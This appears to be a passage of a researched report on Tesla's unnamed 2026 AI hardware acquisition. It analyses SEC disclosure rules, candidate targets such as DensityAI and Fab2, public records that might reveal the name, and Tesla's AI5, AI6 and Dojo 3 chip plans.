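Item 3.02 covers shares that a company sells without registering them with the SEC. According to the SEC staff, a company must file once it makes an enforceable agreement to issue unregistered shares for services, if the number is large enough. So Tesla could not have put off the filing just because its awards vest later. But $2.00 billion would have bought 1% of Tesla, the threshold for filing, only if the share price had been about $53 or less.

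Smaller private sales of stock still belong in the next 10-Q. Tesla entered "None" under the heading for these sales in April, but the heading covers only sales during the quarter, and the agreement came afterward. Any unregistered shares Tesla issued at the closing would belong in the July filing, though a company may describe the recipients there as a class, such as the former owners of an acquired business, without naming anyone.

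### The target's accounts and its name

Rule 3-05 belongs to Regulation S-X, the SEC's rules for financial statements. It requires the buyer of a large business to file that business's own audited accounts, which would obviously reveal its name. The buyer runs three tests, and exceeding 20% on any of them is enough:

- The investment test compares the price with the buyer's market value. Tesla would have had to pay about $273 billion.
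- The asset test compares the two companies' total assets. Tesla had $137.8 billion at the end of 2025, so the target would have needed more than $27.6 billion.
- The income test compares their profits or losses over the last full year. It is the only one that a startup could conceivably fail, because a big loss counts as much as a big profit. At its pace in the first quarter of 2026, Tesla would earn about $3.0 billion before tax in a year, so as a rough guide the target would have had to lose about $600 million.

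An annual loss of that size is hard to square with a company whose owners accepted $222 million without conditions.

The rule applies only to businesses, and the acquired company might count as one under the SEC's definition even though Tesla's accounts treat the purchase as buying an asset. Deloitte points out that companies must apply the SEC's definition separately from the accounting one. The SEC presumes that a whole company is a business, so the acquired company's small size is the safer explanation for why Tesla didn't have to file that company's accounts.

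ASC 805, the accounting standard on buying companies, contains the most direct naming requirement. After a material business combination, the buyer must disclose the acquired business's name, a description of it, the date, the share of voting stock bought and the main reasons for the purchase. These requirements don't apply to an asset acquisition. Tesla's purchase probably qualified as one only because Tesla treated the conditional $1.73 billion as pay rather than as part of the price, so that judgement also exempted the purchase from the naming rule. There is no evidence that Tesla chose the accounting to avoid naming the company, and it would have had little need to, because the rule exempts immaterial deals anyway.

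In April Tesla followed a different standard, ASC 855, which covers events after the closing date of the accounts. If leaving out such an event would make the accounts misleading, the company must describe the event's nature and estimate its financial effect. Tesla's sentence does both, and the standard doesn't require Tesla to name the AI hardware company.

If Tesla believed that ASC 855 required the note, it must have thought the deal fairly important, which is slightly inconsistent with treating the agreement as immaterial under Item 1.01. But companies often include these notes out of caution, so Note 14 is only weak evidence that Tesla thought so.

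### Why shareholders had no vote

The rules did not require shareholder approval, although Electrek wrote in April that Tesla was "essentially asking shareholders to approve up to $2 billion in stock dilution".

Tesla's shares trade on Nasdaq, whose Rule 5635(a) requires a shareholder vote before a company buys another by issuing new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing shares or voting power. Shares that the buyer may have to issue later count toward the total, so the conditional portion of the deal is included. Even so, Tesla would have needed a vote only if it issued at least 751 million shares. A $2.00 billion deal would reach that number only at a share price below $2.67.

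The threshold for a shareholder vote is 5% of the buyer's shares when one of the buyer's directors, officers or major shareholders owns a sizeable stake in the target. For Tesla that is 188 million shares, more than the deal involved, so it would not have needed a vote even if Musk had been one of the sellers.

Nasdaq also requires shareholder votes on new plans for paying staff in shares. Tesla already has a shareholder-approved plan and can make grants under it without another vote. It also did not need permission to create more shares, because its charter authorizes 6 billion and it had 3.755 billion outstanding at the end of March.

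Electrek may have used "essentially" to mean only that shareholders bear the cost, which is true. But Tesla's board could commit the shares on its own authority, and shareholders had no vote on the deal.

### Was the agreement material?

The remaining rule, Item 1.01, is the one most likely to have required Tesla to name the company it bought. It applies when a company signs a "material definitive agreement" outside its ordinary business, meaning one that creates enforceable rights or obligations material to the company. The company then has four business days to file an 8-K giving the agreement's date, parties and material terms.

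If the agreement is a merger or something similar, the company has to disclose more. In its guidance on the form, the SEC (2017) says companies should generally disclose terms such as the price and the conditions for closing, and advises a buyer to describe the target's business, including whether it has operations or revenue. Tesla's April sentence gave a maximum price and the broad conditions on payment, but not the date, the other party or any description of the business beyond "AI hardware".

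The timing of the 10-Q wouldn't excuse Tesla from giving the details an 8-K requires. A company can report an event in a 10-Q instead of an 8-K if the event happened within the four business days before the filing. Tesla filed on Thursday, 23 April, so an agreement signed on or after Friday, 17 April would qualify, and this one may have been signed then. But the 10-Q must still include what the 8-K would have included, in Part II, Item 5. Tesla used Item 5 to describe its 21 April agreement with Musk about his stock options, and attached the contract. It put the acquisition in the notes to the accounts and attached nothing. Tesla therefore seems to have concluded that Item 1.01 didn't apply, rather than that the 10-Q satisfied it.

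Whether that conclusion was right depends on the legal meaning of "material", which comes from US Supreme Court decisions. As the SEC restates it in a passage about cyberattacks, a fact is material if it would very probably matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding whether to invest, or if it would have significantly changed the total mix of information available. Companies have to consider qualitative factors as well as numbers, so a purchase worth 0.15% of Tesla's market value is not automatically immaterial.

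A critic could make a decent case that this purchase was material. The maximum price slightly exceeded the $1.95 billion Tesla spent on research and development in the first quarter. It was also about 20 times the $96 million of acquisitions that, according to Electrek, Tesla confirmed in 2019. Tesla opens the management discussion in its April 10-Q by describing its focus as bringing AI into the real world, and many investors value it on that basis. Hardware that changed its prospects in AI could therefore matter much more than the price suggests. The awards could also wipe out a quarter's operating profit if Tesla had to record a large part of their cost at once.

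The argument that Tesla did not have to name the company rests mostly on the deal's size, and it seems stronger. The whole $2.00 billion comes to about 53 cents per Tesla share. On 22 July, before Tesla published its results, its shares fell 1.3% in regular trading, Shepparton News reported. That is about $5 per share. An investor who would ignore a move of that size has little reason to act on one about a ninth as big.

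The likely cost is also lower than the headline price. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks, the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size. If the recipients had, say, a 30% chance of earning the conditional portion, the expected price would be about $740 million.

So Tesla's judgement looks defensible, but it is much weaker if the technology turns out to be central to Tesla's next chips. Outsiders can't check that without the information Tesla withheld. Under SEC staff guidance, if an agreement becomes material later, the company doesn't have to file a late 8-K, but it must attach the agreement to its report for the period when it became material. A successful deployment might therefore force Tesla to publish the contract, though it could redact some sensitive terms.

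US law requires a company to add whatever is needed to keep its statements from misleading readers. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence. They have to show that the omission made something the company did say misleading. The April sentence's phrase "an AI hardware company" is vague, but it probably isn't misleading, because anyone who reads it can tell that the name is missing.

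### The criticism of the secrecy

Electrek conceded in July that "None of this is illegal", but it objects that investors are paying for something they have no means of judging. Neither of its articles on the deal mentions a lawsuit, a shareholder demand or an SEC inquiry about the disclosure.

That complaint has merit. Investors can calculate the dilution, but without the company's name they have almost no basis for estimating what Tesla gets in return. They can't look up the founders' record, the price that earlier backers paid, or whether the company had ever produced a working chip.

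A name would also let investors check for conflicts of interest, a reasonable concern when Tesla's chief executive runs several other companies. The size threshold for disclosing a conflict is lower. If a Tesla director or executive has a material interest in a transaction worth more than $120,000, SEC rules require Tesla to disclose that person's name and interest, usually in the proxy statement it sends to shareholders before the annual meeting. For a 2026 deal, that would normally mean the spring of 2027, long after the purchase had closed.

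Electrek also contrasted Tesla's silence about the company's name with its openness about its equally large stake in SpaceX. The comparison is a little unfair, because related-party disclosure rules meant Tesla could hardly have kept SpaceX anonymous. But those rules gave Tesla no reason to withhold the AI hardware company's name.

Competition is the most natural reason for the secrecy, and Electrek acknowledged it in April. Before the closing, a rival that knew the target could have made a higher offer or hired away its engineers. After the closing, poaching was less of a risk because the engineers would have lost large awards by leaving, but the name might still have given competitors a clue about Tesla's chip plans. However, a company can't legally withhold the name of the other party to a material agreement just because disclosure would help its rivals.

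In April, it was reasonable to defend withholding the name on the grounds that the deal had not closed and might still collapse. However, buyers routinely name their targets before closing, and Item 1.01 also applies to deals that have not closed. By July this defense no longer applied, and Tesla still had not named the company.

Tesla's best defence is that the deal was small relative to its size. But the criticism extends beyond this purchase, because the 10% threshold for completed purchases lets Tesla spend up to $14.4 billion on a single set of assets without triggering Item 2.01, and that limit rises as Tesla grows. Tesla decides how much to tell shareholders beyond the legal minimum, and one more sentence in July would have been enough to identify the company.

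## Which company did Tesla buy?

As of early December 2026, nobody has established which company Tesla bought. Outsiders have suggested two startups, both on weak evidence. DensityAI, the more popular guess, now looks unlikely because it was negotiating its own funding months after the purchase closed. The evidence for the other, Atomic Semi, comes from an anonymous web page. Tesla probably bought a company that neither the press nor anyone speculating about the deal has named.

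The company's name could appear in the notes to the accounts in Tesla's third-quarter 10-Q (pages 10 to 29). No reporter appears to have found it there, but the notes are the easiest place to check.

### What kind of company fits the filings?

Tesla described an AI hardware company that had a patent, technology that was developed but still had to be deployed, and employees Tesla wanted to keep. Dozens of startups could match that description. The payment terms shorten the list slightly further.

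Startup investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and staff receive anything from a sale. Unless Tesla promised outside investors shares that depend only on deployment, their money had to come out of the unconditional $222 million, and investors who had put in more than that would have had little reason to approve the sale. So the acquired company had probably raised less than $222 million. That would exclude the better-known AI chip startups, such as Cerebras, SambaNova and Tenstorrent, which have each raised far more.

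The conditional $1.73 billion is weak evidence about the team. Split equally, it would come to $86.5 million each for 20 people or $17.3 million each for 100. The real split is surely unequal, with founders getting the most, but the total suggests that either the team has at least several dozen people or Tesla values a few people extremely highly.

The US patent office commonly takes two years or more to grant a patent, so a company that owned one in spring 2026 had probably applied by about 2024. This counts slightly against companies founded in 2025, which include DensityAI if press accounts of its age are right. But the company could have paid for faster review or acquired a patent from a founder or a university, and Tesla may have used "patent" loosely to mean an application.

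### Why suspicion fell on DensityAI

Ganesh Venkataramanan founded DensityAI with Bill Chang and Ben Floering. He had previously led Dojo, the in-house training computer whose team Tesla disbanded in August 2025. Roughly 20 members of the Dojo team joined the startup, according to Electrek's *Tesla loses another top chip engineer to ex-Dojo startup DensityAI*. DensityAI is developing chips and other hardware, as well as software, for AI data centers, and plans to sell to customers in the car, robotics and industrial sectors.

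On paper, this is close to an ideal match. Tesla makes cars and robots, and it already knew the engineers and their work. Musk had also suggested building a new version of Dojo, which the old team would be well qualified to do. If Tesla were rehiring people who had left before, it would have an obvious reason to make most of the price depend on their staying.

Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor in chief, publicly suggested on 28 April that the company was DensityAI, five days after his site broke the story. Basenor's *Tesla's $2B AI Hardware Acquisition*, a post on a vendor's blog, reproduced his message and argued that the terms looked more like an incentive for a valuable technical team than a traditional acquisition. By July the theory was familiar enough that a reader commenting on Electrek's report that the deal had closed mocked Tesla for paying to "hire back a team you fired".

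It's hard to tell how many people reached this theory independently. Lambert also wrote the July report, which described "market speculation" as centering on DensityAI, so he was partly describing an idea he had helped spread. He cited no document or insider. The case for DensityAI therefore always rested on the company being a good fit rather than on a leak, and other companies less familiar to people who follow Tesla could fit just as well.

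### The evidence against DensityAI

In July, Shishuang Sun left his job as Tesla's senior director of AI hardware design and joined DensityAI. Electrek found the move on his LinkedIn profile, which lists his new role as "Packaging and System Hardware". DIGITIMES's *Tesla senior chip engineer joins DensityAI as in-house plans face more strain* (2026) also reported it. DIGITIMES may have relied on the same profile, so the two reports may not be independent, but people's own profiles are decent evidence of where they work.

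Sun had been at Tesla for more than five years in his latest stint, working on both Dojo and the Autopilot computers. He specialized in turning a finished chip design into a working machine, which includes packaging (mounting chips and connecting them to the rest of the system), supplying power and removing heat. He had also worked at Tesla earlier, when it was assembling the team for its first self-driving computer, and in between he managed hardware engineers at the driverless taxi company Waymo.

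Tesla had closed the purchase by 30 June. If it had bought DensityAI, DensityAI's engineers would probably have started appearing at Tesla in July, but Sun moved from Tesla to DensityAI. It seems unlikely that Tesla sent him to a new subsidiary and he updated his LinkedIn profile to match, because a senior director would then have been publicizing a name that Tesla was keeping out of its filings. The article about Sun on Lambert's site, Electrek, also calls DensityAI a "competitor" and never mentions the purchase, though it doesn't explicitly withdraw the earlier suspicion.

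The funding talks are harder to explain away. In September, The Information's *Startup Founded by ex-Tesla Dojo Leaders Nears $10 Billion Valuation* reported that DensityAI was in advanced talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation near $10 billion, citing two people familiar with the talks. *AI芯片初创企业DensityAI正进入融资谈判后期 投后估值接近100亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, added that DensityAI's managers had told potential investors that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, had agreed to buy the startup's chips if they met set performance targets. It also reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was in talks to lead the investment.

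A startup that Tesla wholly owned would have no obvious need for venture capital, and it couldn't sell a stake without Tesla's agreement. Even if the talks have collapsed since September, that would hardly help the theory, because DensityAI's owners must still have had shares to offer during them. The April agreement couldn't have fallen through and left DensityAI free to look elsewhere, because Tesla reported that its purchase closed.

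The gap in price is weaker evidence than the talks. Ten billion dollars is about five times what Tesla agreed to pay, but an AI startup's valuation can multiply within months if a large customer shows interest. The press also learned of the Amazon agreement from people describing what managers had said while trying to raise money, so it may be less firm than it sounds.

### Could Tesla have bought only part of DensityAI?

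Sun's move and the funding talks show that DensityAI still operated as a separate company after June. Both would be consistent with Tesla having bought only part of it.

Tesla's wording suggests that it did more than buy a patent and hire the engineers who understood it. The accounting label "asset acquisition" makes that simpler deal plausible, but in both filings Tesla refers to acquiring "an AI hardware company", which would be a strange way to describe it.

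In a more elaborate version that fits the wording, DensityAI could have moved some of its technology and staff into a new company, then sold that company to Tesla. It might, for instance, have sold a design for robots and kept the data center chip that Amazon was considering. A newly created company would also quite likely own just one patent.

However, no source reports a split like this. Most of the $1.73 billion in conditional awards would presumably go to engineers who left DensityAI for Tesla, and a startup that had just lost such valuable engineers would have a harder time persuading investors to value it at $10 billion. The new investors would also want to know who owned the technology. DensityAI could have kept a license to use it, but that is another assumption.

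Tesla could have bought only part of DensityAI, but the main argument for this is that it would fit an earlier suspicion with the later evidence that weakened it. A partial purchase would be more plausible if DensityAI had transferred a patent to Tesla, or if several DensityAI engineers had moved to Tesla together between April and July.

### Atomic Semi, now Fab2

Sam Zeloof, who became known for making chips in his family's garage as a teenager, founded Atomic Semi with Jim Keller, a prominent chip designer who led Tesla's Autopilot hardware group until 2018. The two set out to use equipment they designed themselves to build small, inexpensive fabs (chip factories) that could produce a prototype quickly.

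The suggestion that Tesla bought Atomic Semi comes from *Tesla Finalizes $1.95 Billion Acquisition of Mysterious AI Hardware Startup*, an anonymous summary of the news. It attributes both this name and DensityAI's to "industry speculation", without identifying anyone who speculated. It also misreports the filing by referring to "patents" when Tesla mentioned only one, and by saying the rest of the price depends entirely on performance milestones, although Tesla also listed service conditions.

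Later events could make the idea that Tesla bought Atomic Semi seem more credible than its source justifies. Atomic Semi renamed itself Fab2 in July 2026 and moved to Texas, where Tesla has its headquarters and is developing the Terafab chip project with SpaceX. Keller's history with Tesla is another link between the companies.

But Texas has been a center of chip making for decades, so a company that builds fabs has good reasons to go there even if Tesla didn't buy it. The new name is, if anything, mild evidence against a sale, because a buyer trying to hide a company's identity probably wouldn't let it introduce itself publicly under a new name within weeks of the closing. Tesla's description also fits badly, because people don't normally call equipment for making many kinds of chips AI hardware.

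There is no known announcement that Tesla or anyone else has bought Fab2, so it is sensible to assume the company is still independent, but this is unconfirmed. A private US company generally doesn't have to publish a list of its owners, and a subsidiary can keep its own brand and premises. A new investment from outsiders after June would be good evidence that Fab2 was not the acquired company, for the same reason that the funding talks count against DensityAI.

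No credible source has named a third candidate. One could list small AI chip startups and rule out those that have raised too much money, but picking one of the rest would be a guess.

### Public records that could reveal the name

Tesla can leave the company's name out of its quarterly reports, but buying a company tends to create records elsewhere. A researcher can search some of these for Tesla and find a company they hadn't heard of. Others are useful only for checking a company they already suspect.

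| Record | Could it reveal an unknown name? | What a match would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Patent assignment | Yes, through a search for Tesla as the new owner | Who transferred a patent to Tesla, and when |
| US antitrust notice | Yes, through a search for Tesla as the buyer | That regulators cleared Tesla to buy the named company |
| Registration of shares for resale | Yes, in Tesla's own SEC filings | Who received the shares, and often why |
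| State merger certificate | Rarely | That a company merged, though perhaps not that Tesla was behind it |
| Staff profiles | Yes, if several people moved together | That Tesla hired a team, but not that it bought the company |

Electrek's account of the closing relies on the 10-Q and cites none of these records.

The patent is the most promising lead, because Tesla has disclosed that one exists. Owners can record a transfer with the US patent office, which publishes the old and new owners of granted patents and published applications. Recording is voluntary, but a buyer that waits more than three months risks losing the patent if the seller sells it again to someone who doesn't know about the first sale. For a transfer at the end of June, that period ended at the end of September.

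A search of patent transfers to Tesla would return many irrelevant results, because Tesla's employees routinely assign their inventions to it. The useful results would be transfers from another company, dated between April and June 2026. Even a perfect search might find nothing. If Tesla bought the acquired company's shares, that company could still own its patent, and there would be no transfer to record. Tesla could also have used a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

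Antitrust records might name the company, but only if it and Tesla asked for a shorter waiting period. In 2026, US law generally required buyers and sellers to notify the government before completing a deal worth more than about $134 million, then wait, usually for 30 days. The government keeps these notifications confidential, but if it grants a request to end the wait early, the Federal Trade Commission publishes the names of both companies. The government suspended these early terminations in 2021 and resumed them in 2025.

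A published notice naming Tesla and a small AI hardware company, dated between late April and June, would almost settle the question. The lack of one would mean very little, because Tesla had time to wait the full 30 days and still close by the end of June. Tesla also might not have had to notify anyone, since the law exempts some deals below about $536 million when the target has few assets and little revenue. The $222 million unconditional part is under that limit, so the exemption could apply if antitrust law treats the awards as pay, as the accounts do.

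Other countries disclose more about acquisitions, as a separate Tesla deal showed in November. The News International's *Tesla moves to acquire German robotics supplier EMAG to boost Optimus* (2026) reported that Tesla had notified Germany's Federal Cartel Office of its plan to buy EMAG, which makes machine tools for producing the gears in humanoid robots. The office published the filing, so EMAG's name became public, though the financial terms did not. EMAG can't be the company Tesla bought in the spring, because Tesla was still seeking approval to buy it months after that purchase had closed. The purchase of a US startup would have appeared in a similar German filing only if the startup did substantial business in Germany, and a company that had yet to deploy its technology may well not have.

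A share registration could also identify the company. If the sellers received unregistered Tesla shares, they would usually have to wait six months before selling them on the market. Tesla could shorten the wait by registering the shares for resale, and the registration document would normally list the holders and explain their connection with Tesla. The founders' names would then identify the company. But SEC staff allow a company to describe small holders as a group instead of naming each one, and the deal involves only about 0.14% of Tesla's shares. Tesla also has less reason to register the shares as time passes, because for a purchase that closed by 30 June, the six months end by the end of December.

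If Tesla took over share awards that the acquired company had already granted to its staff, it would probably register them on a Form S-8, which typically names the original share plan and so could identify the company. If Tesla instead granted new awards under its own plan, a Form S-8 for those awards would disclose nothing about the company.

State merger filings are more useful for checking a suspected target than for finding one. Buyers often create a temporary subsidiary and merge it into the target, and the companies then file a certificate with the state where the target is incorporated, which for startups is usually Delaware. The certificate names the merging companies, but the subsidiary's name may not mention Tesla, and Delaware's register is searchable by company name rather than by ultimate owner. Someone who suspected Fab2 could check whether it had filed a merger certificate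 in the second quarter. A later change of officers or business address, particularly a move to Tesla's headquarters in Austin, would be further evidence that Tesla bought it.

Tesla's next annual report, due in early 2027, could also reveal the company's name. It will include an exhibit listing Tesla's subsidiaries, although Tesla can leave out minor ones. The list wouldn't show what Tesla paid for the company.

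Staff may well be the first to reveal which company Tesla bought. Tesla also quietly bought DeepScale, a startup that fitted AI software onto less powerful computers. DeepScale's chief executive announced online that he had joined the Autopilot team, and Reisinger (2019) wrote about the purchase within days of it in *Why Tesla Quietly Acquired DeepScale, a Machine Learning Startup That’s ‘Squeezing’ A.I*. The people behind the current deal have much more to lose if their agreements require silence, but keeping dozens of engineers from updating their profiles for years would be difficult.

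One engineer moving to Tesla would prove almost nothing, because Tesla regularly hires from chip startups. It would be convincing if a founder and several colleagues left the same small company for Tesla in the second quarter, and that company then stopped recruiting or raising money. Together with a patent transfer from that company, this would be enough to identify it as the acquired company with reasonable confidence, even if Tesla never named it.

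## Which AI chips does Tesla design, and where could the bought technology fit?

Tesla designs the AI4 chips that drive its cars. It is also developing AI5 (mainly for its Optimus humanoid robots), a successor called AI6, and a data center chip called Dojo 3. The acquired company's technology more plausibly belongs in a later chip than AI5, or in equipment that powers, cools or connects AI5 chips in a data center. It probably isn't inside AI5 itself, because Tesla finished designing that chip in the same month it agreed to the purchase. Tesla has not described the technology, so this is an inference from its chip plans.

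AI chips do two main jobs, training and inference. Training produces an AI model. To train a driving model, thousands of chips process recorded video and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference runs the finished model, for example to turn camera images into steering and braking many times a second. Training chips need a lot of fast memory and fast connections to each other, while an inference chip in a car or robot works almost alone, on limited power.

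### Dojo's end and return

Tesla built its Dojo training computer from its own D1 chip, which held a grid of small processors, according to TechInsights' *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training*. Tesla mounted the chips in tiles and the tiles in trays. Every processor connected directly to its neighbors, even across tile boundaries, so a complete system formed one large, flat grid.

A tile joined 25 D1 chips with a total of 11 GB of SRAM, according to ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026). SRAM is very fast memory built into the processor chip itself, but it takes up much more space per byte than DRAM, the ordinary memory that computers keep in separate chips.

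The D1 exchanged data with other D1s very quickly, but it had no interface to external memory, which TechInsights expected to cause problems. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 160 GB. Holding that in SRAM would have taken about 15 tiles, or 375 D1s. Two of Nvidia's H100s, the standard AI data center chips of 2023, have that much memory combined.

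Musk called Dojo a "long shot" in January 2024, according to The Decoder's *Tesla has shut down its Dojo supercomputer project*. In August 2025, Tesla disbanded the Dojo team, which had already lost engineers to DensityAI. The project's head, Peter Bannon, was also leaving the company. Musk explained that Tesla should not divide its resources between "two quite different AI chip designs" (Verdict, 2025). He said AI5 and AI6 would be excellent for inference and "at least pretty good for training".

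Tesla was dividing its resources again by April 2026. In its first-quarter update, it said it was still developing Dojo 3 to reduce the cost of training over time. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* reported that Dojo 3 would abandon the SRAM-centered design. Tesla now plans to build it from chiplets (small chips that work together as one processor) and high-bandwidth memory, or HBM (stacks of DRAM placed very close to the processor).

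That would fix the D1's main weakness, but Dojo 3 has little in common with its predecessors beyond the name. ServerNews reported that Tesla has given no speed, memory size, manufacturing process or date for it, though at least some versions seem to be intended for use in space. The clearest gap in Tesla's chip plans is in training chips, because it had lost much of the team that built the original Dojo before it restarted the project and agreed to buy the company.

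### What AI5 and AI6 are supposed to do

The table compares the four current and planned chips. TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, measures raw arithmetic speed. Names such as "3 nm" label generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer ones.

| | AI4 | AI5 | AI6 | Dojo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Inference in cars | Inference in Optimus, some training | Inference in robots and cars, some training | Training |
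| Raw speed | 216–576 TOPS (press estimate) | 2,000–2,500 TOPS | About 4,000–5,000 TOPS (inferred) | Undisclosed |
| Memory | 16 GB | 72 GB | 144 GB | HBM, amount undisclosed |
| Manufacturer | Samsung, 7 nm class | TSMC, 3 nm, and Samsung, 2 nm | Samsung, 2 nm | Undisclosed |

Tesla has never published AI4's speed. The estimate in 快科技's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026), a Chinese summary of the November roadmap, starts from the official 72 TOPS of the previous chip and Musk's remark that AI4 was three to eight times as powerful. The memory figures for AI5 and AI6 come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026), which reported in October that Musk had cut both. (Tesla's roadmap also renames the chips SI4, SI5 and SI6, for "super intelligence", but Musk himself was still writing "AI4" two weeks later.)

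AI4 is limited more by memory than by speed. Tesla's latest driving software already fills the chip's memory, according to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI6芯片有望创下单块晶圆可用算力的纪录* (2026). In April, Musk announced an interim version, AI4 Plus, with 32 GB per chip instead of 16 GB, as Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) reported.

AI5 has one large processor surrounded by 12 memory packages. Tesla left out the graphics and image processors that such chips usually have, so the design fits in half a reticle, according to 42HOW's *Tesla's AI Advancements*. A full reticle is the largest area that a chip-making machine can print in one exposure. Smaller chips are cheaper because more of them fit on each silicon wafer and a random defect ruins less of the wafer. Musk argues that Tesla only has to satisfy itself, while Nvidia has to satisfy many kinds of customers.

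Musk and the press have described AI5 as five, eight, ten, twelve or forty times better than AI4. Most of these figures are compatible. In November 2025, TrendForce's *Musk* (2025) gave AI5's speed as 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS, five times that of AI4. IT之家 explained that the fivefold figure is for one AI5 against the pair of AI4 chips in each car, so AI5 is ten times as fast as a single AI4. Musk's latest figure is also about ten, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* (2026).

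Musk reached the 40-fold figure by multiplying an eightfold gain in computing power by a fivefold gain from optimizing the silicon, so it would apply only to work that benefits from both. But 快科技 multiplied AI4's estimated TOPS by 40 and got 8,640 to 23,040 TOPS for AI5, which is several times the speed Musk has given.

The same problem affects AI6. Tesla's roadmap puts it at 80 times AI4, and press reports converted that to 17,280 to 46,080 TOPS. But 80 is twice AI5's multiple of 40, and Musk has said AI6 will have "roughly 2X" the performance of AI5, according to Tesla North's *Tesla AI5 Chip Coming in 2027, AI6 to Follow in 2028* (2025). Doubling AI5's raw speed gives about 4,000 to 5,000 TOPS. Nvidia's Rubin, which is already shipping, reaches about 17,500 at 8-bit precision, so AI6 would have to compete on cost and power use rather than speed.

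In August, Musk said AI5 could deliver two to three times the performance per watt of Nvidia's products in cars and robots, at perhaps 10% of the cost (Lee, 2026, *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips*). Some cost advantage is plausible, because Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin and Tesla would be making chips for itself. Until someone outside Tesla can test an AI5, the efficiency claim rests entirely on Musk's word.

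AI5's arithmetic speed and memory capacity are close to those of an H100, which reaches about 1,980 TOPS at 8-bit precision and has 80 GB of memory. But Tesla chose LPDDR5, a low-power DRAM common in phones and laptops, while the H100 uses HBM, which is much faster and more expensive. AI5 should therefore compare less favorably with an H100 in training than it does in TOPS.

Tesla plans to use faster LPDDR6 memory in AI6 and to pair nearly half of the chip's AI computing blocks with SRAM to reduce delays from main memory. In July 2025, it signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung, which will make AI6 in Texas and supply chips through 2033. Spread evenly, the contract is worth about $2 billion a year, roughly the headline price of the acquired company, but it pays for manufacturing rather than design.

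### Promised and actual dates

| Milestone | Earlier promise or plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI5 tape-out | Nearly complete on 23 November 2025 | Announced on 15 April 2026; Samsung's version followed by July |
| AI5 volume production | 2027, later narrowed to the second half | Second quarter of 2027 |
| First product with AI5 | Cybercab | Optimus, around April 2027 |
| AI6 volume production | Mid-2028 | 2029 to 2030, by one press estimate |
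| Time between new chips | 12 months, later cut to nine | Probably two years or more between AI5 and AI6 |

Tape-out is when a company sends a finished chip design for manufacture. Musk announced AI5's tape-out on 15 April (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip*). Mujtaba, in *Tesla AI5 AI Chip Taped Out, Elon Musk Shares First Pictures*, used the markings on the module in Musk's photo to date it to the week of 23 March. Making an advanced chip takes months, so a module from March can't have come from a design that Tesla finished in April. The photo may show an earlier version, or Musk may have announced the tape-out long after it happened. In either case, AI5's design was close to final before Tesla signed the purchase agreement.

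Samsung needed its own version because its manufacturing process differs from TSMC's. Tesla wants its software to run identically on both versions. In July a Samsung engineer wrote on LinkedIn that Samsung's version had taped out, then deleted the post, according to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026). The TSMC version had taped out several months earlier (Shilov, 2026, *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*).

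Tesla's dates for AI5 production have moved both earlier and later. In June, IT之家 gave the second half of 2027. In the October earnings call, Musk said AI5 would go into Optimus around April, according to the Chinese translation in 财联社's *特斯拉财报会* (2026). On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) put the start of production in the second quarter. To meet the April date, Tesla would have to put some of the first chips produced into robots.

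Supply could delay the chip further. Global Unichip, a TSMC affiliate, is reportedly handling TSMC's version and is likely to give its limited 3 nm capacity to large cloud customers first, according to *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026). The same report warned that AI5 might not reach cars in large numbers until 2028. Samsung may make up some of the shortfall. Its plant in Taylor, Texas, is starting production early to make Tesla's chips, according to a September report, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026).

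The shortage matters less for cars than it once would have. Tesla originally planned to put the first AI5 chips in the Cybercab, its driverless taxi, according to TeslaMagz. On 22 November, Musk wrote that AI5 was going to Optimus and "Cars will remain at AI4", a chip he considers good enough for superhuman driving (Faisal, 2026, *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*).

AI6 has slipped the most. In November 2025, Musk was aiming for mass production by mid-2028. A year later, press coverage of the roadmap gave a date of 2029 or 2030 for the chip. Musk has also talked about developing a new chip every nine months, a pace Tesla has never come close to.

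### What Tesla still buys for training

Tesla trains its models on two clusters at its factory in Austin, Cortex 1 and Cortex 2. It measures their capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Cortex had reached 81,000 in October 2025, according to Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*. By April 2026, Tesla put Cortex 1 at more than 100,000 and Cortex 2 at more than 130,000, although the second figure includes capacity not yet in use.

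Tesla doesn't publish how many chips of each type the clusters contain. When it closed Dojo, it planned to get most of its computing power for training from Nvidia and AMD, The Decoder reported. It also relies on outside suppliers, including SK hynix and Micron, for its own chips. Musk's photo of AI5 shows SK hynix memory, and in the July earnings call he thanked Micron for reserving memory for Tesla at a time of "pretty insane pricing", according to StatementDog's transcript, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

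AI5 is supposed to reduce this dependence. In October 2025 Musk wanted to order more AI5 chips than Tesla's products needed and use the surplus in data centers. He now says Optimus and Tesla's training clusters will use the chip first. Matching the raw speed of both Cortex clusters would take roughly 200,000 AI5s. Tesla designed AI5 mainly to run a robot, and getting that many chips to train one model together is a different engineering problem.

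### Which gaps could the acquired company fill?

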